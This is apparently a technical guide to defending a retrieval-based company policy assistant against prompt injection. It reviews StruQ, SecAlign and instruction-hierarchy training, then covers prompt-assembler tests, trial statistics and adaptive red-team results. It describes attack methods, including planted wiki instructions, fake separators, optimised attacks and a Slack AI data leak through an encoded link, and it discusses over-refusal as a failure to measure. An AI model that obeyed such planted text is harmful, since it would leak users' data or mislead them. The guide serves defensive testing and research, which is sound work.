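In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside role produced a statistically significant improvement. The largest gain in those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination used about 30 tasks, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

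Repeating the claim also drew attention to it, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. With Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely raised the rate. Putting it in brackets or a tag without a new role raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, still well below the 70% for the system memory block. A nonsense tag in the same role did worse than the memory tag, so the word "memory" contributed too.

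So role labels can matter a great deal, which seems to conflict with the probe results. The results may differ because a short sum doesn't sound like any particular speaker, so its wording does little to counteract the label.

Chen, Su and colleagues measured whether models pointed out errors, which is different from whether they obeyed planted instructions. In another test, they put a false claim in an outside role on tasks the models had previously solved, and the models adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. But Qwen2.5-72B adopted it 70% of the time when instructed to treat the memory block as true and not verify it.

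The policy assistant's system message therefore shouldn't describe retrieved documents as always correct. It can give the current handbook precedence over other sources, which settles conflicts without telling the model to stop checking. The 3.3% figure is little reassurance for this assistant, because a model can't work out a company's holiday limit the way it can recalculate 5 × 16.

### StruQ

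Several training methods are designed to make models rely on the boundary itself. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the prompt into two parts, one for trusted instructions and one for data. In the policy assistant, the company's instructions and the employee's question would go in the first part and the retrieved blocks in the second.

The method has two components. The front end, which is ordinary software, separates the parts with reserved tokens. It deletes any text in the data that could produce those tokens, repeating until none is left.

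The other component is training. Half of the examples are ordinary pairs of a task and its answer. In the other half, examples without data stay unchanged, while each example with data has an instruction from another example added to that data, sometimes after a fake separator and a fake reply. The correct answer is always a response to the trusted instruction only. The added instructions come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to write attacks by hand.

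Chen, Piet and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the attack success rates with an ordinary model and with StruQ.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Exact copy of the separators | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Near copy of the separators (best variant) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
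| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's internal values | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The front end doesn't remove every near copy of the separators, so the model has to distinguish those that remain from the real ones. The trained models had learned to do this, but ordinary models failed. The quality of Llama's answers didn't measurably change, and Mistral's score fell by about one point.

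Optimised attacks still succeeded more than half the time. They require access to the model's weights, which someone editing a company wiki could have for an open model but not for a closed one. The refined attacks didn't need that access, and they often tied the planted instruction to the user's task. StruQ's training used instructions chosen at random, so the models had little practice with planted instructions related to the task.

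### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that StruQ teaches the model which answer is right but not which one to avoid. Because a model can produce an enormous number of answers, making the right one more likely may leave the attacker's answer likely too.

SecAlign trains on both. Each example has a prompt with a planted instruction, a good answer to the trusted instruction, and a bad answer to the planted one. The training reduces a number called the loss, which the two methods define differently:

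```
StruQ:     loss = −log p(good)

SecAlign:  loss = −log σ( β × (G − B) )
           G = log p(good) − log p₀(good)
           B = log p(bad)  − log p₀(bad)
```

`p` is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and `p₀` is the probability that the same model gave to it before this training. `G` and `B` measure how far each answer's probability has moved. The function `σ` turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and `β` is a constant set to 0.1.

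At the start, neither log probability has changed, so `G − B` is 0, `σ` gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the bad answer's log probability then falls by 20 while the good answer's stays the same. `G − B` is now 20, `σ(2)` is about 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. StruQ's loss would not have changed.

Without a defence, the strongest attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, two models already trained to follow instructions. StruQ reduced those rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%, with no loss in answer quality. SecAlign's training included only simple attacks, so the resistance extended to kinds of attack not used in training.

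*May I have your Attention?* (2025) used attacks designed around a model's architecture to break defences based on fine-tuning, the group that includes StruQ and SecAlign. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, even if those attacks were strong at the time.

Both methods also teach the model to ignore every instruction in the data. This suits the policy assistant, which has no reason to follow instructions in a document, but not a coding agent that should follow a project's README file.

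### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's training covers more than two levels. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the instruction hierarchy as a rule about sets of answers. The model starts with every possible answer and takes the roles in order of priority. `C` is the set of answers that satisfy a role's instructions:

```
allowed₀ = all possible answers
allowedᵢ = allowedᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ    if at least one answer remains
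allowedᵢ = allowedᵢ₋₁         otherwise
```

Suppose the company requires a citation for every claim. If the employee asks for a two-sentence answer, the model can follow both instructions and should write two sentences with citations. If she asks for no citations, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore her request.

This rule leaves a gap for retrieved text. The booking software supplier's advice to refer questions to its support desk may not conflict with anything the company or the employee has said. The model could then follow that advice from a tool message under this rule, although OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool messages no authority by default. If the system message forbids following instructions in retrieved text, the advice conflicts with the system message.

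Guo and colleagues trained a model on this rule using simple tasks, such as answering only "yes" or "no" or keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the first model break the rule, tested it, and revised it. A short program checked the first model's answer and rewarded that model if it had followed the rule. As the first model improved, the attacking model had to find harder messages.

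Such training can teach a model to refuse everything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included some tasks with harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, resistance to attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) summarises the results for GPT-5 mini. TensorTrust is a set of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past each other's instructions.

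| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| TensorTrust, system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI's conflicts, system against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CyberSecEval 2, which includes prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
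| Share of answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on prompt injections comes from a fixed set of attacks. When 127 paid testers could keep refining their attempts on tasks from IH-Challenge, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the model was trained and 11.7% afterwards. A second model call that checked each answer for violations reduced this to 7.1%. The testers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 before training.

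Guo and colleagues then trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the improved one. The attacker's success rate started low but kept rising, and the answer check only slowed the rise.

Repeating the company's instructions after the lower-priority text helped the original model and only slightly reduced its ability. For the trained model, extra defences helped less and reduced ability more, and some weakened its resistance. Old reminders may therefore no longer help when a developer upgrades to a better-trained model.

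### Marking the origin of every token

A role marker appears only at the start of a message, perhaps thousands of tokens before the sentence it applies to. Some researchers have changed the model's input to mark every token with its origin.

A model normally converts each token ID into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second embedding for the token's level in the hierarchy:

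```
input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its level
```

During fine-tuning, the model learns an embedding for each of four levels, numbered 0 to 3, which is added to the embeddings of the tokens at that level. The word "ten" in a wiki block would therefore have different input values from "ten" in the company's instructions. Someone editing the wiki can't change the level of its text, because software assigns the level based on which part of the application supplied the text. ASIDE, a related design, rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding learned values to them.

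Both designs give the model a signal that retrieved text can't forge, but the signal helps only if the model uses it. A level's embedding could have little influence on later layers if the text's wording strongly suggests another role. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds more patterns for it to recognise. Tests should also include attackers who know the design and adapt to it, as attackers did with StruQ and SecAlign.

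*Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) considers how the parts of a prompt relate to one another as well as their roles. It reports better resistance to known attacks and to a new kind of attack that exploits tool calls and still worked on leading models.

A company can't add any of these designs to a hosted model. With an open model, it would need to fine-tune the weights and use serving software that tracks each token's level. For most developers, these designs are therefore something to look for in a future model.

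### Memorised attacks or a general rule

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections because they have memorised attack patterns. Their main evidence is the probes and earlier work in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores failed against attackers who could adapt.

The IH-Challenge results are hard to explain by memorised phrases alone, because the trained model also improved on attacks and tasks that weren't in its training, including cases where a simple program couldn't check the answer. It didn't reject many more harmless requests outside its training set either. On TensorTrust prompts where the user's request was allowed, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.91 before training.

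But a model could learn a broad suspicion of text that tries to change its task, which would help it resist many new attacks without tracking roles or using their labels. Guo and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations, and Ye and colleagues didn't probe the trained model. The human testers' 11.7% is compatible with either explanation.

Training without attack text may help to distinguish learning a general rule from memorising attack wording. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its examples from pairs of ordinary text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each instruction to get the two answers that the training compares. A model trained this way has less attack wording to memorise, so any resistance it gains is more likely to come from a general rule.

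The most direct test puts the same harmless request in two places. The model should comply when the employee asks for an answer in capital letters, but not when a wiki page contains the same request. A model that recognises only attacks may comply both times, because the request doesn't look malicious.

On this evidence, hierarchy training improves how models handle new cases, so the claim that they only memorise is too strong. But nobody has shown that, after this training, the role label determines which instructions a model follows.

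### Questions to ask when choosing a model

A provider's statement that its model follows an instruction hierarchy leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. These questions are more useful:

1. Which roles did the tests cover? A good score on conflicts between system and user messages doesn't establish how the model treats a tool result, and the mock tool results tested by Gros and Gleave often made attacks more successful.
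2. Did the tests include planted instructions that conflict with nothing, such as the supplier's advice to contact its support desk?
3. Could the attackers revise their text after seeing the model's answers, and how many attempts did they get?
4. How often does the model refuse or ignore harmless text? The policy assistant has to explain a handbook sentence such as "submit the form by 1 December" without treating it as an attack.
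5. Do the results apply to the version, reasoning setting and provider that the application will use? OpenAI calls its trained version of GPT-5 mini an internal model, so its scores don't automatically apply to the public one.

If a provider can't answer the question about harmless text, the developer can easily test it with existing documents. The capital-letters request is another easy test, and the developer can run it in every role the application uses.

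### Limiting tools and data

Even a low failure rate adds up when many people retrieve the same page. In the human test of the trained GPT-5 mini, about 0.4% of attempts succeeded. If a planted sentence had that chance of working each time and 200 employees each retrieved it once, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the wiki task differs from the one in the test, so this only illustrates the scale of the problem.

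Removing the assistant's ability to send email limits the damage, but its answers can still leak data. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Slack AI, an assistant that searches workplace messages. An attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When another user asked about a confidential message, the assistant retrieved both texts and followed the instruction. Its answer contained a link with the confidential text encoded in the address, and clicking the link sent that text to the attacker.

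The user was entitled to read both messages, so ordinary access permissions wouldn't have prevented the leak. The application could have blocked it by removing any link that didn't come from its own records, or by keeping the public post out of a prompt that contained private messages. For the policy assistant, this means showing only links from the provenance records, and leaving wiki blocks out of the prompt when an employee asks about her own leave balance.

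## Testing the prompt assembler and retesting after changes

The policy assistant needs two kinds of tests. Assembler tests examine the finished prompt without calling a model, and they must all pass because they check ordinary code. Model tests send prompts to the model many times and measure rates, such as how often it follows an instruction in the wiki text. A team that mixes the two might accept missing source IDs in 2% of prompts as model error, or spend weeks rewording a warning when the problem is that the assembler put wiki text in the system message.

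### Rules for every prompt

| Rule | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every block has a valid source ID | Look up the ID and compare the block with the stored chunk |
| No block is cut without a mark | Require a note in the block wherever its text differs from the stored chunk |
| No source exceeds its cap | Count the blocks and tokens from each source group |
| No retrieved text appears in a privileged message | Put a unique made-up word in every test chunk and search the system and developer messages for it |
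| The company's instructions survive overflow | Compare the system message with the approved text, character by character |
| The prompt fits | Add its token count to the output reserve and compare the sum with the context limit |

In code, the checks could look like this:

```
for block in prompt.blocks:
    stored = index[block.chunk_id]          # fails if the ID doesn't exist
    assert block.source_id == stored.source_id
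    assert block.text == escape(stored.text) or block.has_change_note
    assert block.has_header and block.has_closing_mark

for group, count in blocks_per_group(prompt).items():
    assert count <= cap[group]

for message in prompt.privileged_messages:
    assert not any(word in message.text for word in test_words)

assert prompt.system_text == approved_system_text
assert prompt.tokens + output_reserve <= context_limit
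```

The tests take their expected values from the index and the configuration, because tests based on the assembler's own labels would miss its labeling errors. If the assembler puts text from an archived memo under a handbook's ID, the text won't match the handbook chunk stored in the index, and the test fails. When the assembler merges several chunks into one block, the test has to compare the block with each chunk.

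The marker-count check belongs in the same set of tests. Most of these checks are also fast enough to run on live requests, where a failed check should stop the prompt before it reaches the model.

### Boundary cases

Some length bugs appear only within a few tokens of a limit, so randomly chosen documents may never trigger them. In the earlier example, the assistant has 5,918 tokens for retrieved text, and nine blocks of 600 tokens leave 518. Adding a tenth block of 517, 518 or 519 tokens tests totals just under, at and just over the limit. With a cap of three blocks per source, the ten blocks have to come from at least four sources.

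| Case | Test data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One token under, at and over the limit | A tenth block of 517, 518 and 519 tokens | The first two fit whole, and the assembler drops the third or shortens it with a mark |
| A chunk longer than the budget | A handbook chunk of 7,000 tokens | The assembler shortens it between sentences with a mark, or reports that it left it out |
| The same chunk from two sources | The handbook's holiday sentence, pasted into the wiki | One block with both source IDs, which counts towards the handbook's cap |
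| Two chunks that differ in one number | The handbook's five days and the memo's ten | Two blocks, or only the handbook's if the assembler excludes old documents |
| A script that uses more tokens | A translation of the handbook in which each character takes about one token | The count comes from the tokenizer, and no cut leaves part of a character |
| A chunk that quotes markup | A wiki page that shows a closing mark and a role marker in an ordinary sentence | The assembler escapes the closing mark, and the role marker stays plain text |

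In the duplicate case, if the shared block counted towards the wiki's cap, three higher-ranked wiki tips could push the official rule out of the prompt.

The translated handbook exposes assemblers that estimate tokens by dividing the number of characters by four. If the text takes one token per character, a chunk of 2,240 characters takes 2,240 tokens, but the estimate is 560. With the chunk's header and eight ordinary blocks, the total is 7,080 tokens instead of the estimated 5,400. Some tokenizers also split one character across several tokens, so a cut between tokens can leave an unreadable fragment.

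### A model test with a harmless instruction

For the model test, the team adds a sentence to one wiki chunk asking AI assistants to include the word "marigold" in their answers. None of the test questions is about flowers, so code can check whether the model followed the instruction by searching each answer for the word. The instruction is harmless, so the team can run the test thousands of times on a copy of the real system.

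The assistant can include the word in an answer without obeying the instruction, for example when it warns the employee about the instruction in a wiki page. A person should therefore read every answer that contains the word.

Three control runs show whether the test works:

1. Remove the instruction from the wiki. The word should never appear.
2. Put the same instruction in the employee's message. The word should appear nearly every time. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a similar precaution in AgentDojo, which also runs each attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If a model can't do the task when a user asks for it, a failed attack doesn't show resistance.
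3. Run one design twice and compare it with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Any difference is noise, and a difference between two designs has to be larger to mean anything.

The team can then change one factor at a time and send the same questions to both versions.

| Factor | First version | Second version | What stays the same |
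|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Blocks in a user message | Blocks in the result of a search tool | The text and order of the blocks |
| Position | The wiki block comes first | The wiki block comes last | The order of the other blocks |
| Length | The instruction ends a 100-token chunk | The instruction ends a 560-token chunk | The other blocks and their order |
| Delimiter | Fixed marks | Marks with a random value | The text, role and order |

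Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used this design with 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They put the same injected text in either a tool's output or its description, and kept the task, tools and scoring unchanged. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer in one place was less safe in the other. Moving the text from the output to the description raised attack success from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

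Such large gaps were unusual. For the median model, testing only the output understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But a team that tests its model in only one place can't tell whether that model has a large gap.

Tests that change one factor at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. A warning protected GPT-5.4 when the untrusted text was in a user message, but Gros and Gleave found no such protection when the text was in a mock tool result. The team should therefore also test the complete design it plans to release.

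A model that ignored every document would never write "marigold", and it would be useless. Each run therefore needs three more measurements:

- **Answer quality** is the share of answers that are correct, including conditions such as "permanent staff".
- **Citation accuracy** is the share of claims that the cited block supports.
- **False refusals** are harmless questions that the assistant refuses, or harmless passages that it treats as attacks. The test documents should include instructions meant for people, such as "submit the form by 1 December".

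Defences against prompt injection can sharply reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on agents with tools. Two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, removed so much useful text that task completion without any attack fell by a quarter to a half. With another defence, DRIFT, the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%, although the standard attack had succeeded against that model only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

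### How many trials are enough

Suppose the word never appears in 300 trials. If the true rate is `p` and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is `(1 − p)^300`. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

300 clean trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper bound. Sixty clean trials give a bound of about 5%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

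Comparing two designs takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose design A fails 6 times in 200 and design B fails twice. The rates are 3% and 1%, so A looks three times as bad. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error of such a difference:

```
SE = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 200) ≈ 0.014
95% interval = 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.014 ≈ −0.007 to 0.047
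```

The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that either design is better. This formula is rough when there are so few failures, but an exact test leads to the same conclusion. Two equally good designs would split eight failures at least this unevenly about 28% of the time. The team would need about 770 trials of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 3% and 1%.

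Miller recommends comparing designs question by question when both have answered the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Here the best case for B is that A also failed the two questions B failed, which leaves four that only A failed. Equally good designs would produce a four-to-none split 12.5% of the time, so even this doesn't establish that B is better. They would produce a six-to-none split about 3% of the time.

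These calculations assume independent trials, but variants of one template are not independent. Suppose the 300 trials used ten sentences, each reworded 30 times. If a model recognises one wording of a sentence, it will probably recognise the others. In the extreme case, all variants of a sentence succeed or fail together, so the team has ten results instead of 300. With no failures in ten, the upper bound is about 26%.

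Real tests fall between these extremes. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after he accounted for questions that shared a passage, as though the test had about a ninth as many questions. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts them as one unit. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. When nothing has failed, Miller's formula and resampling both give a standard error of zero, so neither helps. The team should report the number of distinct templates next to the number of trials.

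Repeating the same question has a similar limit. In Miller's worked example, collecting four answers to each question halves the variance of the result, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Asking four times as many questions would remove three quarters of it.

Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four factors and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one harmless change looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, if the comparisons are independent. Holm's method, which *evalci* includes, corrects for this. It requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

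Even a correct interval applies only to a particular set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US measurement standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, and it's what matters to employees, who will ask questions that aren't in the test. A 1% bound from fixed sentences also doesn't limit the success rate of someone who edits the wiki to mislead the assistant, because an attacker keeps whichever sentence works rather than picking one at random.

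### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates applications for office work, team messaging, travel and banking. An agent gets a user's task, such as paying a bill, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instruction. The first version combined 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that AgentDojo has over 900 combinations.

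After each run, code checks what has changed in the simulated application, for example whether money has left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent could fool the judge too. The benchmark reports three rates:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | User tasks completed when there is no attack |
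| Utility under attack | Security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
| Targeted attack success rate | Security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal |

A low attack success rate is useful only alongside the other two metrics, since an agent that does nothing would have a rate of zero. The 629 cases share tasks and goals, and the standard attack uses the same wording for all of them, so they amount to far fewer than 629 independent trials.

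AgentDojo wouldn't replace the policy assistant's own tests, because it measures whether agents take harmful actions, not whether an answer cites the handbook for a rule that came from the memo. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences effective on one benchmark often failed on others. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and found that greater capability alone didn't make a model more resistant to attack. A team therefore still needs to run the security tests when it switches to a more capable model.

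Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks to the AgentDojo framework, because a defence can easily block any particular attack. Many evaluations have nevertheless used the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences relied on prompt wording, training, filters, or information hidden from the attacker. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of attacker they expected to do best, gave it plenty of computing power, and let it revise its attempts after seeing the results. They checked successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

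Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less to work with. It learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and it had six rounds to revise its attack. The table compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's tasks.

| Study | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o mini | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
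| Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o mini | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o mini | ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, on GPT-4o mini | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed test was the most misleading of these four results on GPT-4o mini. Its failure rate reached 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but their attacker could see the filter's confidence score, and someone editing a company wiki could not. Anyone reporting an attack success rate should therefore describe the attacker, including what it could see and how many attempts it had.

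Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive results may also come from how the test cases were chosen. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attack success rates against some defences were low under fixed attacks but reached up to 50% under adaptive ones. However, the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 chosen as vulnerable.

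The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The policy assistant's tests should therefore include requests such as "follow the wiki's steps for carrying over holiday" as well as simple questions about the number of days.

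An adaptive test that finds no successful attack can also mislead. *RAISED* describes an automated search that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence, but does not count this as evidence of robustness because the search itself may have failed. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

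*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than 90%, but they are measured per attempt, with failed drafts included, and a persistent attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

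The participants could read the conversation before writing their text, so they knew more than most real attackers would. The models are also no longer the newest. Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition with new models and scenarios because fixed security tests go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition had run again several times by August 2026.

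For the policy assistant, the team can give a few colleagues a test copy, a description of its defences and a fixed number of hours to attack it. Their goal can be harmless, such as getting the word "marigold" into an answer. The report should include the number of attempts and how many succeeded. Successful attempts belong in a private set of regression tests, but blocking those sentences doesn't fix the weakness they exploited.

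Anything the assistant must never do needs a check in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations in which a model had to protect secrets from an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three doesn't apply to that result because the attacks built on earlier ones and so weren't independent, but a developer can read and test the filter's code directly. The policy assistant's filter, which removes links from outside its own records, can have a test that must pass every time, like the assembler's tests.

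### Changes that require a retest

The assembler tests take almost no time or compute, so the whole set should run after every change. The table shows which assembler tests each change is most likely to break and which model tests to repeat.

| Change | Assembler tests to watch | Model tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider or reasoning setting | Context limit, marker count | All of them, including the adaptive test |
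| Tokenizer | One token under, at and over the limit; scripts that use more tokens; marker count | None if a set of reference prompts produces the same token IDs, otherwise all |
| Chat template | Marker count, privileged messages | The harmless instruction in each role, answer quality, false refusals |
| Chunk size | Source IDs after merging, marks on cuts | Answer quality, citation accuracy, the instruction in short and long chunks |
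| Token budget | Overflow, caps set as a share of the budget | Answer quality, citation accuracy, the instruction in the first and last blocks |
| Retriever or re-ranker | Duplicates, caps | Answer quality, citation accuracy, how often each source reaches the prompt |
| New source | Source group and cap, quoted markup, unusual scripts | The instruction in a document from that source, false refusals on its ordinary text |
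| Compaction rule | Instructions and block IDs after several compactions | Rule-following, citations and the instruction in long conversations |

A change to the reasoning setting is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment used small models and deliberate fine-tuning, so its results don't show what a commercial update will do. But a company that lowers the reasoning setting to save money should retest as it would for a new model.

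Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Running the model tests on a schedule, perhaps monthly, can catch such changes.

Old and new results are comparable only if the scoring stays the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping the same criteria and graders across versions and recording what changed in the test, why, and how it affected the results. If the team has to replace the grader, it can rescore the saved answers with the new one. The guidance excludes adversarial testing, so it applies best to the measurements of answer quality and citations.

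### The release rule

The team should write its release rule before it sees the results. For the policy assistant, the rule could be:

1. Every assembler test passes.
2. The 95% upper bound on the harmless-instruction rate is below 1%, counting related variants as one trial.
3. Answer quality and citation accuracy have each fallen by less than three percentage points, even at the worst end of the 95% interval. The false-refusal rate has risen by less than three points on the same basis.
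4. Nobody in the adaptive test has made the assistant take an action or reveal data that the company has forbidden.
5. If a result is too uncertain to meet its limit, the old version stays in use while the team runs more trials.

The third condition guards against the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as evidence that a change did no harm. A small test rarely finds a significant difference. Suppose the team asks both versions the same 500 questions, and the versions differ in correctness on 10% of them. The interval then extends about 2.8 points on either side of the measured change, just narrow enough for a version with no measured loss to pass.

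A strict limit can also reject good versions. With 300 trials, the second condition allows no failures, so a version with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass only 41% of the time. With 1,000 trials, it allows up to four failures, and the same version would pass about 82% of the time.

### The log for a failed prompt

When a test fails, or an employee reports a wrong answer, an engineer needs the exact prompt. Running the search again may not recreate it, because someone may have edited the wiki since. The log therefore has to include:

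- the versions of the assembler code, the configuration, the chat template, the tokenizer and the search index
- the model's full name, the provider, and settings such as temperature and reasoning
- the question, the earlier messages, and any compaction summary
- the search query and every candidate, including the blocks that the assembler dropped and why
- the chunk IDs, document versions and stored text behind every block, in order, with any changes
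- the random value in the delimiters
- the final list of messages, with its token count and a hash
- the answer, any tool calls, and the provider's own token count

Another assembler test can confirm that the log is complete by rebuilding the prompt from a log entry and comparing its hash with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, the log is missing something, such as the random value or the text of an edited page.

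Rebuilding the prompt doesn't guarantee the same answer, since a model can respond differently each time. The engineer should run the prompt perhaps 20 times to see whether the failure is frequent or rare, then remove one block at a time to find which one affects how often the failure occurs.

The log also contains employees' questions, some about medical leave. The company should limit who can read it and delete old entries on a schedule. Before a failed prompt becomes a permanent test case, someone should replace any personal details with invented ones and check that the failure still happens.
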